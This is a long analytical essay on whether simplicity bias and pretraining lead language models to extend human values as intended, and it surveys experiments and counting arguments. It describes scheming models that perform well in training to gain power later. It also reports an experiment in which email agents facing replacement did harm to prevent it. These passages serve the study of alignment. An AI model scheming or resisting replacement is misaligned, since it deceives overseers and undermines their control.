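# Do neural inductive biases and pretraining make AI systems extend human values as intended?

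## The question and the terms it needs

Value extrapolation means the judgments that an AI system's learned values produce in cases that no human feedback covered. Companies shape the behavior of language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, by showing them good answers and rewarding some answers over others. Most of that feedback concerns ordinary requests, but the models also handle requests that nobody foresaw. Whether they handle those requests as the people behind the feedback intended depends on two influences that the feedback doesn't determine: the tendencies of neural network training itself, and the expectations a network absorbs from human writing before any feedback begins. Researchers disagree about how far anyone can rely on either.

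### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The weights start out random. In pretraining, developers feed the network large bodies of text and adjust the weights so that it predicts the next token better (the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a large base model from Meta that was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It added George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the calendar, much as a web page might.

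Some developers add midtraining, which is further training on documents before training on feedback starts. The term has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out, but the documents are usually more specialized than the pretraining text. The next stage is fine-tuning on demonstrations, in which people or other models write good responses to a set of prompts and the network learns to predict them. Raters then compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned network that outputs a single score, to score the picked answer higher. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. For mathematics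 and code, an automatic checker can replace the reward model.

Models are trained on much less feedback than pretraining text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for a family of models whose data the Allen Institute for AI has published in full. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and midtraining used 100 billion. Fine-tuning for the smaller of the two reasoning models used about 2.27 million prompts. About two thirds of those were mathematics and code, and only about 90,000, or 4%, came from safety datasets. Later training used 200,000 preference pairs and roughly 100,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Prompts and tokens are different units, so these figures don't give an exact ratio.

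The developers labeled those 200,000 pairs without human judges, by taking one answer from a large model and one from a much smaller model and counting the large model's answer as better. Cost is one reason for such shortcuts. Lambert estimates that good human preference data costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, its 2022 model whose training method others copied, on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. Even a far larger collection would cover the possible cases sparsely, because people can only rate the cases that somebody thought to show them.

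### Underdetermination, inductive bias and the pretraining prior

When several functions fit the training data equally well, the data underdetermine which of them a network learns. In an example from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), the training conversations express preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Those preferences could come from a taste for affordable things, a taste for American things, or a taste in cheese with no wider meaning. These three possibilities predict different answers when the trained model is asked about art or transport, but nothing in the conversations favors one over another.

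Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer one function over others that fit the data equally well. One kind is simplicity bias, a preference for functions with short descriptions, which researchers have measured in some networks. The pretraining prior is the set of expectations about text, people and AI systems that a model has after pretraining and before any feedback. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The same developer built two reward models from the same preference data, one on Google's Gemma and one on Meta's Llama. For a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model gave its top score to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom".

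The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means the weight that a hypothesis carries before the evidence arrives, and reinforcement learning gives it a fairly exact sense. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the tuned model's output probabilities move away from those of the model they started with. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) sets out what the ideal result of such training looks like:

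tuned probability of an answer = (1/Z) × starting probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If two answers to the same prompt have equal rewards, the exponential term is the same for both, so the ratio between their probabilities stays exactly what it was in the starting model, before the feedback.

Real training only approximates this formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. The formula also describes answers to prompts, so applying it to whole value functions, as the question here requires, is an analogy. And the prior may matter less as later training grows. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, took 147,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining,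 and Lambert notes that the share has been rising since. He expects that only the lighter recipes for later training will merely draw out what the base model already contains.

### What "intended" can mean

Intended extrapolation means the verdicts that raters meant the model to reach on cases their feedback did not cover. If the raters never considered a case, they had no verdict in mind, so some rule must supply one. The verdict could be what they would say if asked today, what they would endorse after learning the relevant facts and thinking the matter over, or what follows from a written statement of principles, such as the constitution or "Model Spec" that some developers publish. Li and colleagues describe that document as the statement of the intended generalization. A rater may approve a proposal today and reject it next week, so these rules can give different answers even for one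 person.

The intended verdict is harder to define when many people are involved. Lambert observes that preferences change over time and with how a screen displays the options, and a reward model reduces all of this to one number. He also points to the impossibility theorems of social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, which show that no method can meet every fairness criterion at once. Majority vote, an average, and a policy of leaving contested questions to the user would each produce a different "intended" verdict. When raters disagree and there is no agreed rule for combining their judgments, there may be no single verdict for a model to match. We can still ask whether the model's verdict falls within the range that informed raters would accept, and some verdicts fall outside that range however it is defined.

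Experimenters get around the difficulty by choosing the intended lesson themselves. Li and colleagues, for example, decided in advance that the cheese examples should teach affordability or, in a second version, American culture. Such experiments can test whether training reaches the chosen target, but not which target people in general would choose.

### Three value functions and one hard case

Suppose developers collect feedback on everyday advice. A man asks how to sleep better, and raters prefer the answer that recommends regular hours over the one that recommends whisky. At least three value functions fit that choice:

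- what the person would endorse on reflection,
- what raters approve of,
- how much pleasure the person reports.

He would endorse keeping regular hours if he thought about it, the raters like the answer, and he feels better in the morning. Suppose these three criteria also agree on every other question in the dataset.

Now a firm offers a procedure that edits a person's desires so that her present circumstances satisfy them. A woman has wanted to write a novel for years but has never found the time. After the procedure she will no longer want to, and she will report being happy. Under the pleasure function, she should have the procedure. Under the approval function, she should have it whenever the description that raters read is attractive enough. Endorsement on reflection depends on when she reflects, since afterwards she will be glad she went ahead. In this example, the intended verdict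 is the one she would give beforehand if fully informed, and she would refuse. No amount of feedback about sleep bears on which of these verdicts a trained model gives.

Bayes' rule makes this exact. For two functions f₁ and f₂ and training data D:

P(f₁ | D) / P(f₂ | D) = [P(D | f₁) / P(D | f₂)] × [P(f₁) / P(f₂)]

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds after seeing the data. The first bracket compares how well the two functions fit the data, and the second is the prior odds. If both functions fit equally well, the first bracket equals one, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds, and even a million more comparisons of the same sort would not change them.

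As a prior, we can give each function the weight 2^(−L), where L is the length of its shortest description in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Suppose the lengths before pretraining are 104, 100 and 101 bits. The weights are then in the ratio 1 : 16 : 8. Now suppose pretraining shortens the description of reflective endorsement from 104 to 98 bits and doesn't change the other two. The ratio becomes 8 : 2 : 1. The description could shorten in this way because a network trained on a lot of text about people's considered judgments can refer to them briefly.

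| Value function | Bits before | Share before | Bits after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement on reflection | 104 | 4% | 98 | 73% |
| Rater approval | 100 | 64% | 100 | 18% |
| Reported pleasure | 101 | 32% | 101 | 9% |

The numbers are invented. Nobody has measured the description length of any of these functions, and whether neural network training weights functions this way at all is an empirical question.

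One version of the idea that pretraining shortens descriptions has been measured. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, and then let the program call a pretrained model. On a test of grade-school mathematics, a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to 72.2%. The pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without such a program. When programs could call only a 7-billion-parameter network with random weights, the best one tried scored 1.1%. These tasks all come with a way to score answers, but there is no answer key for what a person would endorse on reflection. The method also gives only upper bounds on complexity, since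 a shorter program may always exist.

The example's result also depends on how much pretraining shortens the approval function. Human writing is full of approval, such as reviews, likes, applause and letters of recommendation, so pretraining might shorten that function too. If it fell from 100 bits to 94, the shares would be about 6% for reflective endorsement, 93% for approval and 1% for pleasure. Only the differences between lengths affect the shares, so pretraining helps only if it shortens the intended function more than it shortens the rivals.

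### The hopeful and the doubtful position

Those who expect training to extend values roughly as intended make this claim. They argue that people write constantly about what they value and why, and correct themselves and one another when a pleasure or a popular choice turns out to be a mistake. A compact summary of human values would help a network predict such writing. Feedback would then only have to select that summary, since using it is an easy way to score well. John Wentworth gave an early version of the argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He held that human values may be a natural abstraction, a summary that many different learners would arrive at because of how the world is structured. He put the chance that networks trained for prediction would end up with a simple internal representation of human values at about 70%. He gave the remaining steps only a 10 to 20% chance of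 succeeding even if that representation exists, and put the overall chance at about 10% in the short term.

Doubters argue that nothing in this process specifically favors the intended function. Raters get tired and wrong answers can persuade them, so a function that models how the feedback was produced will fit the data at least as well as one that models the values behind it. Wentworth himself regarded this as the main obstacle. His path works only if the data are good enough to point to human values but too noisy to reveal how people collected them, and he allowed that there may be no data that meet both conditions. In the arithmetic above, reflective endorsement leads approval by 4 to 1 after the helpful kind of pretraining. Adding a comparison in which a rater fell for flattery, and which the approval function makes twice as probable, cuts the lead to 2 to 1. A second such comparison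 erases it, and a third puts approval ahead. On this view, more feedback of the usual kind can make matters worse, and good conduct on familiar requests is weak evidence of good conduct on unfamiliar ones.

### Representing values and acting on them

Much of the disagreement depends on the distinction between representing the intended values and acting on them. A model represents the intended values if something inside it tracks what people would endorse and the right question or measurement could bring this out. Whether training makes the model act on that representation is a separate question. Wentworth illustrates this with a molecule-by-molecule simulation of some humans. The simulation contains everything there is to know about their values, as their bodies do, but nobody could use it to pursue those values without first locating them in the simulation. He wrote that the hard part is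 pointing to the values, not learning them.

A language model could correctly predict that the would-be novelist will refuse the procedure, explain her reasons better than she could, and still recommend it as her adviser. Its answers to a quiz about her values would be evidence only that it represents them. An experiment by Li and colleagues bears on the gap between representing values and acting on them. They tested models as company email agents that learn they will be replaced and could do harm to prevent it. Models trained only on documents explaining the intended principles, or only on demonstrations of them, showed far more harmful behavior than models trained on both.

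The worked example skips over the same gap. If reflective endorsement takes only 98 bits to describe given the pretrained model, that is a fact about what the model represents. The 73% share follows only if fine-tuning also favors functions in proportion to how briefly the pretrained model can express them, so someone who doubts this could accept the 98-bit figure and still reject the 73% share.

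## What is known about simplicity bias in neural networks

The worked example weighted each value function by 2^(−L), where L is its description length in bits, so each extra bit halved its probability. Experiments on small networks have found a bias of roughly that form. But these experiments measured functions far simpler than any set of human values, and nearly all of them began from random weights, whereas fine-tuning begins from a pretrained model. Their relevance to value extrapolation depends on exactly what they measured.

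### Measuring description length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. For a typical random string, no program is much shorter than the string itself. No procedure can compute this length for every string, because that would require knowing which programs ever stop. Experimenters therefore use computable stand-ins.

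The stand-in that matters most here is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a method of file compression. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied it to Boolean functions, which take inputs of 0 or 1 and return 0 or 1. With seven inputs there are 128 possible combinations. Writing down the function's answers in numerical order gives a string of 128 characters that describes it completely. The compression method splits this string into a dictionary of phrases, once forwards and once backwards, and the score is

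K = log₂(n) × (phrases forwards + phrases backwards) / 2

where n is the length of the string. For n = 128 the logarithm is 7, so a function that needs 12 phrases each way scores 84. A function that always answers 0 scores 7. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared this measure with four others:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Entropy | how evenly the answers divide between 0 and 1 |
| Boolean expression complexity | operations in a short logical formula for the function |
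| Generalization complexity | how often changing one or two inputs changes the answer |
| Critical sample ratio | share of inputs with a close neighbor that gets a different answer |

The measures correlate, but each misses some simple patterns. The function that copies its last input produces the string 010101…, which has maximum entropy even though it is simple. Lempel-Ziv complexity detects this pattern but misses others. For example, it rates the digits of π as random, although a short program can print them. Valle Pérez and colleagues leave open which measure best captures real-world regularities.

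### From weights to functions

A network's weights fix the function it computes, and the technical name for this correspondence is the parameter-function map. Many settings of the weights produce the same function, and some functions have vastly more settings than others. If someone draws the weights at random, the probability P(f) of getting the function f reflects how much of the space of settings belongs to f. Valle Pérez and colleagues apply a bound from earlier work on input-output maps in general:

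P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is one of the stand-ins for Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network's architecture but not on f.

The bound comes from a coding argument. Anyone who knows the architecture and the distribution of the random weights could, in principle, work out P(f) for every function and give more common functions shorter code words. A function that comes up once in 1,000 draws gets a code word of about 10 bits. A program containing a description of the map from weights to functions plus this code word can print the function. The function's shortest description therefore can't be much longer than the two together, so a probable function is never very complex.

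The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), suspects that this argument is nearly empty. It works for any distribution over weights, so it seems to show only that probable functions have short codes in a scheme designed to give them short codes. A condition on the bound partly answers this objection. The map must itself be simple compared with the functions it produces. If somebody rigged the distribution to favor one very complicated function, the description of the distribution would have to contain that function, the constant b would be huge, and the bound would rule nothing out. Ordinary architectures with ordinary random weights have short descriptions. Even so, the bound is only an upper limit on probability, and Valle Pérez and colleagues say plainly that it doesn't prove that any particular map is biased. Carlsmith finds the experiments more substantial than the theorem,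 because the measure of simplicity they use, Lempel-Ziv complexity, wasn't derived from the network.

### Random networks and Boolean functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues ran their main experiment on a network with seven inputs, two layers of 40 neurons and one output, which can express almost all of the 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) Boolean functions of seven inputs. They drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. The curve that fits the counts gives the most common function about 1% of all draws, whereas even one repeat would have been extremely unlikely if all functions were equally likely. Every function with a high probability had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference. Extending the curve to functions too rare to be sampled gives probabilities that span about 39 orders of magnitude,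 though the counts themselves can cover only about ten.

They also tested a larger network of the kind used for images. They drew 250 random settings of its weights, recorded how each labeled 1,000 photographs, and estimated how probable each labeling was. The probable labelings were again the simple ones, with simplicity this time measured by the critical sample ratio.

### Whether training keeps the bias

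Developers train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error and could have biases of its own. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compares the functions it finds with those left by an idealized alternative: drawing random weights again and again and discarding every network that gets any training example wrong. This alternative amounts to Bayes' rule, with P(f) as the prior and a likelihood of one for functions that fit the training data and zero for the rest.

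For each task they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starts, stopping each when it made no errors on the training set. They defined the function a network had learned as its labels for a set of test examples, and counted how often each function occurred. Random sampling would have taken far too long, so they estimated its results with Gaussian processes, statistical models that networks match exactly in the limit of infinite width. The tasks were two-way classifications of handwritten digits, clothing, film reviews and radar data.

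The two sets of probabilities agreed closely across several architectures and variants of gradient descent. Among functions that fit the training data, the estimated probabilities varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training found the tiny fraction with the highest probabilities. The choice of optimizer had only a slight effect. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the parameter-function map, not from gradient descent.

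This agreement depends partly on choices in the idealized model. In the earlier comparison by Valle Pérez and colleagues, training and sampling matched much less closely when the random weights were assumed to have a narrower spread. *Almost Bayesian*, an ICLR 2026 paper by Hennick and De Baerdemacker, models the late stage of gradient descent as diffusion through a porous material. Under reasonable settings, it arrives at an altered form of the Bayesian posterior that accounts for which regions training can reach from its current position. If that is right, the starting point matters more than simple resampling would suggest, which is important for fine-tuning because it starts in a region determined by pretraining.

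### Why this explains generalization on ordinary data

A network with more weights than training examples could memorize the examples and answer at random on other inputs. Theorists puzzled for decades over why this usually doesn't happen. A bias toward simplicity is a natural explanation, but a weak bias isn't enough because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. If each has a prior of 2^(−K), every level of complexity gets about the same total weight. If the prior is slightly weaker, say 2^(−0.9K), the total weight doubles with every 10 bits of complexity, so functions at 100 bits have 32 times the total weight of those at 50 bits.

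Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this account by changing the strength of the bias. Earlier studies could not do that, so some other property of the networks might have explained their success. The researchers used ten-layer networks with a type of neuron that makes the simplicity bias weaker when the starting weights are more spread out. They trained the networks from 1,000 random starts on 64 of the 128 possible inputs to a Boolean function, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and choosing among them at random does no better on the test than guessing.

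On simple targets, the strongly biased network made far fewer errors than the weakly biased one. This advantage shrank as the targets became more complex, and both networks did poorly on very complex targets. In the weakly biased network, the simplest functions still had about 10^25 times the average probability, but this was not enough to offset the number of complex functions. When the training set covered 100 inputs, 10,000 samples from the strongly biased network contained no solution with a complexity above about 70, while those from the weakly biased network contained none below that level. Larger networks trained on handwritten digits and photographs behaved similarly, although the researchers could measure only part of what they had calculated for Boolean functions.

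They could also predict which levels of complexity training would favor. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs will fit m randomly chosen training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. For example, a function that is wrong on a tenth of inputs fits 64 examples about once in 850 tries. They multiplied this probability by the prior weight of each complexity level, and the result matched actual training well.

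That calculation partly supports the hopeful position, because the networks ended up near the right function when the target was simple, even though the training data left an enormous number of functions open. So underdetermination alone doesn't prove that a model will extend its training badly. But the calculation assumes that training and test cases come from the same pool. A value function that goes wrong only on procedures for editing people's desires has an ε of zero on everyday advice, so again only the prior separates it from the intended function.

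The prior is also far too coarse for this use. The 2025 predictions concern levels of complexity, each containing a great many functions. In the worked example, reflective endorsement and approval were two bits apart, a factor of four in probability. For strings of 128 characters, Lempel-Ziv complexity moves in steps of 3.5, so it cannot measure a two-bit gap. Functions also tend to lie near the bound only on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of four is a small deviation. The evidence is strong that networks favor a simple rule over random memorization, but weaker on which of two fairly simple rules they favor when the two agree on all the training data.

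### When a simpler rule also fits

In the Boolean experiments, the function the strongly biased network learned most often was usually simpler than the target. Such an error may matter little on familiar data. It matters more when a simple rule and a more complex one both predict the training labels perfectly but make different predictions on new data.

In one dataset from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), a single straight cut along one coordinate separates the two classes. Several other coordinates separate them just as well, but along these the classes alternate in five bands, so a classifier needs more cuts. A network could learn the straight cut, any of the banded patterns, or a combination. To find out which it had learned, the researchers scrambled either the straight-cut coordinate or the banded ones, then measured how well the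 network still ranked members of one class above members of the other. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

Scrambling the simplest feature lowered the score to 0.5, while scrambling all the complex features left it at 1.0, so the networks were relying only on the simplest feature. The result held for three types of network and for another dataset in which the simplest feature had five bands and the others seven. Adding additional complex features did not help, even though a network that used several of them could have relied on those when the simplest one failed.

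Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations of simplicity bias relied on partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a "feature". They define the term rigorously and establish the bias for networks with a single hidden layer, which are much simpler than modern language models. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can do harm even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, because one group's examples are more complex for the model than another's.

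*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* goes further and recommends a bias against very simple solutions to hard problems. If a problem took evolution millions of years to solve and engineers have failed to solve it for decades, a trivial rule that seems to work probably depends on some superficial regularity in the training set. Part of the paper's proposed remedy is to train a deliberately small network first to detect such shortcuts. By the same reasoning, if working out what people would endorse on reflection is a hard problem, we should be suspicious of a very short rule that fits all the feedback.

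These results don't contradict those on Boolean functions. A bias toward simplicity leads to the intended function when that function is the simplest one that fits the data, and away from it otherwise. None of these experiments settles which case applies to human values, or what that implies for the goals an AI system acquires.

### The choice of language

So far "simple" has meant short in some language, and the language affects the answer. Kolmogorov complexity is relative to a chosen universal machine, which in practice means a programming language. A function that takes one line in a language with the right built-in command may take a page in another. The standard reply is the invariance theorem. For any two universal languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every function f,

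|K_A(f) − K_B(f)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter for B written in language A. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest B program for f gives an A program for f that is longer only by the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction. The constant doesn't depend on f, so it becomes negligible for very long descriptions, which is why many discussions drop it.

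Carlsmith objects that it isn't clear when such a constant can safely be dropped, since it may determine which of two particular functions is simpler. Suppose reflective endorsement takes 98 bits in language A and approval takes 100, so that endorsement is favored by 4 to 1. If c is only 10 bits, the theorem allows endorsement to take 108 bits in language B and approval to take 90. Approval would then be favored by 2^18, or about 260,000 to 1. Interpreters for practical languages are far longer than 10 bits. Such a reversal may not happen, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

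One response is that some things really are simpler than others and that all the usual measures track this imperfectly. Carlsmith calls this view simplicity realism and declines to assume it, though he grants that different measures often agree. They agree in the Boolean experiments, which is reassuring when differences in simplicity are large. No sensible language gives "always answer 0" a longer description than a random table of 128 answers. The choice of language matters when two functions are almost equally simple, which may well be the case in disputes over value functions.

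Carlsmith often uses a different notion of simplicity, the number of parameters a network uses to encode an algorithm. This avoids the arbitrary choice of a programming language and refers to something training has to work with. He leaves open how to measure this number. This notion also makes simplicity depend on the particular network, so the ranking of algorithms can change with the architecture or the training.

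### Transformers and pretraining

There is some direct evidence that small changes in a network alter what it learns easily. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 6,000 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each neuron in a transformer usually applies a fixed curve to its input. The researchers replaced this with a curve learned from one kind of data, such as web text, code or school mathematics. They then froze the learned curve and trained new networks from scratch on the same or a different kind of data.

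Networks with curves tuned to their own data learned better or faster on all seven datasets. Curves tuned to mathematics did worse than the standard design on natural language and code, while those tuned to language did reasonably well on mathematics. The benefit disappeared when the researchers tuned the curves on scrambled text, which keeps the word frequencies but destroys the structure, so the curves had captured something about how each kind of data is organized. The study measured how well networks predict text, not the description length of what they learned, and its largest models had 120 million parameters. *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) deals with training and complexity more directly, and reports a drift toward simplicity in networks whose weights take only two values.

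Mingard and colleagues (2025) think much of the recent progress in large language models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimizer adds to the simplicity bias present at the start.

The bound on P(f) also changes its meaning after pretraining, because it requires a map with a short description. In fine-tuning, the map from weight adjustments to functions includes the pretrained weights, which hold information from trillions of tokens of text. This makes the map's description enormous, so the bound no longer excludes functions that are complex in the ordinary sense. The coding argument then holds only if K(f) means the length of the shortest description of f for someone who already has the pretrained model. The worked example used invented numbers for this quantity, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured something similar. A function with high Lempel-Ziv complexity can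 therefore have a short description given the pretrained model.

In the transformer experiments, earlier training changed what new networks learned easily later. The new networks started with random weights and took only the shape of two curves, 128 numbers in total, from the earlier data. Fine-tuning, by contrast, starts with every weight of the pretrained model.

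## Arguments from counting and from simplicity about which values training selects

The experiments on small networks don't show which of two fairly simple value functions a language model will learn when both fit the feedback. Much of the case for pessimism therefore rests on a counting argument that seems to require no experiments. It compares the number of value functions that fit the feedback with the number that also extend it as intended.

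### The counting argument

Applied to value extrapolation, the argument runs as follows:

1. Many value functions fit all the feedback.
2. Few of them give the intended verdicts on cases that the feedback did not cover.
3. Training is no more likely to reach one of those few than any other function that fits.
4. So training will probably reach a function that gives unintended verdicts.

The usual support for premise 2 comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment. He has long argued that human values are complex, in that they consist of many separate concerns that no short formula captures. Suppose the feedback leaves 20 details of someone's values open, with two possible settings for each. Then 2^20, or about a million, value functions fit the feedback, and only one has every detail right. This made-up example works only if the details vary independently. If a single concept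 the model already has fixes all 20, there may be only a few serious candidates.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an artificial superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth, a thesis quoted in *IABIED Book Review* (2026). The book's website gives a short answer to why an AI would steer toward anything other than what its developers trained it to steer toward: "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." A reader quotes that line in the discussion below Belrose and Pope (2024), *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay that argues against this kind of reasoning. The line states premise 1, which supports the conclusion only together with premises 2 and 3.

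### Carlsmith's strict and hazy versions

Carlsmith states the argument most carefully, but he was writing about scheming. He defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later. In what he calls the strict version of the argument, a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because high reward is useful to it whatever that goal is. More schemers than non-schemers therefore earn high reward, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

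The hazy version of the counting argument is that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still get high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. This version has no explicit count, and Carlsmith admits that it is "not especially principled", but he finds it more convincing.

The inference from "more numerous" to "more probable" carries over to value extrapolation, as does the hazy version's appeal to our ignorance about training. But Carlsmith's reason for thinking that the alternatives are so numerous does not. A schemer that wants to turn the universe into hydrogen can still advise a bad sleeper to keep regular hours, because good answers help it stay in use. A model that isn't scheming gives that advice only if its values favor it. So the rivals to the intended function must themselves match the raters'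 judgments in every covered case, as approval and reported pleasure did in the sleep example.

A model can also extend values wrongly without deceiving anyone, so an argument that scheming is unlikely doesn't show that a model is likely to extend values as intended. Carlsmith distinguishes schemers from misaligned models that pursue something that merely coincided with the specified goal during training, and from those that pursue reward itself. The reported-pleasure function resembles the first kind's goal, and the rater-approval function resembles the second's.

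### The memorization parody

Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. To generalize, a network has to learn a fairly specific function, while a network that memorizes its training data can do anything on other inputs. More functions memorize than generalize, so training should produce networks that memorize. This argument has the same form as the strict version, and its conclusion is false.

Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 training problems right is

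19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561

Belrose and Pope tried to calculate what share of the functions that fit the training problems also get more than half of the other problems right, but the share was too small for their mathematical software. Yet the network did generalize. The counting argument also suggests that wider networks should do worse, since they can express more functions, but they usually do better.

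Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. As evidence, Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks got nearly everything right in training and did no better than chance on new examples. Their weights were often close to those of networks that generalize, yet ordinary training doesn't end up at these bad solutions.

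Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule of giving every possibility equal probability when we have no reason to favor any. A falling die turns through every orientation but almost never comes to rest on a corner. The principle also gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a blog post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. If we draw a chord at random across a circle, how likely is it to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside?

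| How to draw the chord at random | Probability that it is longer |
|---|---|
| Pick two random points on the circle | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point along a random radius as the midpoint | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle as the midpoint | 1/4 |

Each method gives equal weight to its own set of possibilities. Value functions raise the same difficulty, because we could count complete lists of verdicts, computer programs, or settings of a network's weights. One reader of the post objected that the intended values would take up a tiny part of almost any such space. The post's author replied that this is a counting argument about counting arguments. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, a vanishingly small fraction would produce one with legs, but evolution regularly produces legs. The author still thinks that counting provides some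 evidence, but weaker evidence the further the count is from how training works. That seems to me fairer than the "no evidence" in Belrose and Pope's title.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had read a draft of their essay, made a similar case in his memo *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). He argued that the relevant quantity is how much of the space of weight settings leads to each outcome, which is much harder to estimate than a number of functions. He claimed only to have refuted a common argument for expecting scheming, and did not argue that alignment is easy. He also excluded systems that developers deliberately train to act as autonomous agents, and such training has since become common.

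### Counting programs instead of functions

A commenter on Turner's memo points out that the people best known for counting arguments, such as the researcher Evan Hubinger, don't endorse the version that counts functions. They count programs or weight settings instead. A simple function then counts many times, because many programs compute it.

In the addition example, suppose that programs are 20,000 bits long and that 1,000 bits are enough to specify addition. The other 19,000 bits can take any values, so 2^19,000 programs add correctly. A program that memorizes has to store 992 answers, each of which is one of 19,999 possible sums and takes about 14.3 bits. The answers take up roughly 14,000 bits and leave about 6,000 free, so at most around 2^6,000 programs memorize, whatever they do on other problems. Programs that add therefore outnumber programs that memorize by about 2^13,000 to 1.

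The count now predicts that the network will generalize, so the memorization parody doesn't refute it. The worked example used the same 2^(−L) weighting for value functions. This weighting also shows why schemers and value functions need separate treatment. If any long-term goal will lead a model to give good answers in training, the bits that specify a schemer's goal can vary freely, while those that specify a value function can't, because the function has to match the raters' choices by itself.

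In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, however, one critic asked what counting adds to the pessimist's argument once simplicity determines the weights. Any one lottery ticket will probably lose because most tickets lose and every ticket has the same chance. If simple functions get far more weight, premise 3 has to be replaced with a claim about the total weight of the unintended functions, which counting can't establish. A defender replied that, under every reasonable measure he had tried, the unwanted generalizations still outweigh the wanted ones. The critic then asked why this doesn't rule out the things deep learning already does well. For example, chatbots follow instructions in other languages even when the examples that taught them to follow instructions were in English. I don't think the defenders have a good general answer, but they do have a reason to treat values differently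 from language or addition, which depends on how people find and test learning methods.

### Trial and error, and unlike cases

Researchers found networks that generalize by trying many architectures and training methods, measuring the errors on test examples, and keeping what worked. Belrose and Pope write that deep learning must be strongly biased toward generalizing the way humans want, since otherwise it would have no economic use. But part of that bias comes from people who could see which methods failed. People can select for good values this way only where they can recognize a bad verdict. Developers notice when a chatbot gives cruel or absurd advice, and they change the training, but they have no known correct answers for checking the procedure that edits the would-be novelist's desires.

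A defender of the hazy version can accept the history too. It was reasonable to give memorization substantial weight before anyone had trained large networks, and experiments then settled the question. Experiments could also settle how values extend, but only if they test values on cases that differ from the feedback in the relevant way.

The addition test did not differ in that way, because its problems were of the same kind as the training problems. The mathematics that explains such success has the same limit. Wilson (2025), in *Position: Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that long-standing theory accounts for why very large networks generalize. One of the tools he names is the countable hypothesis bound. In its standard form, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function f satisfies

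error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √[(ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

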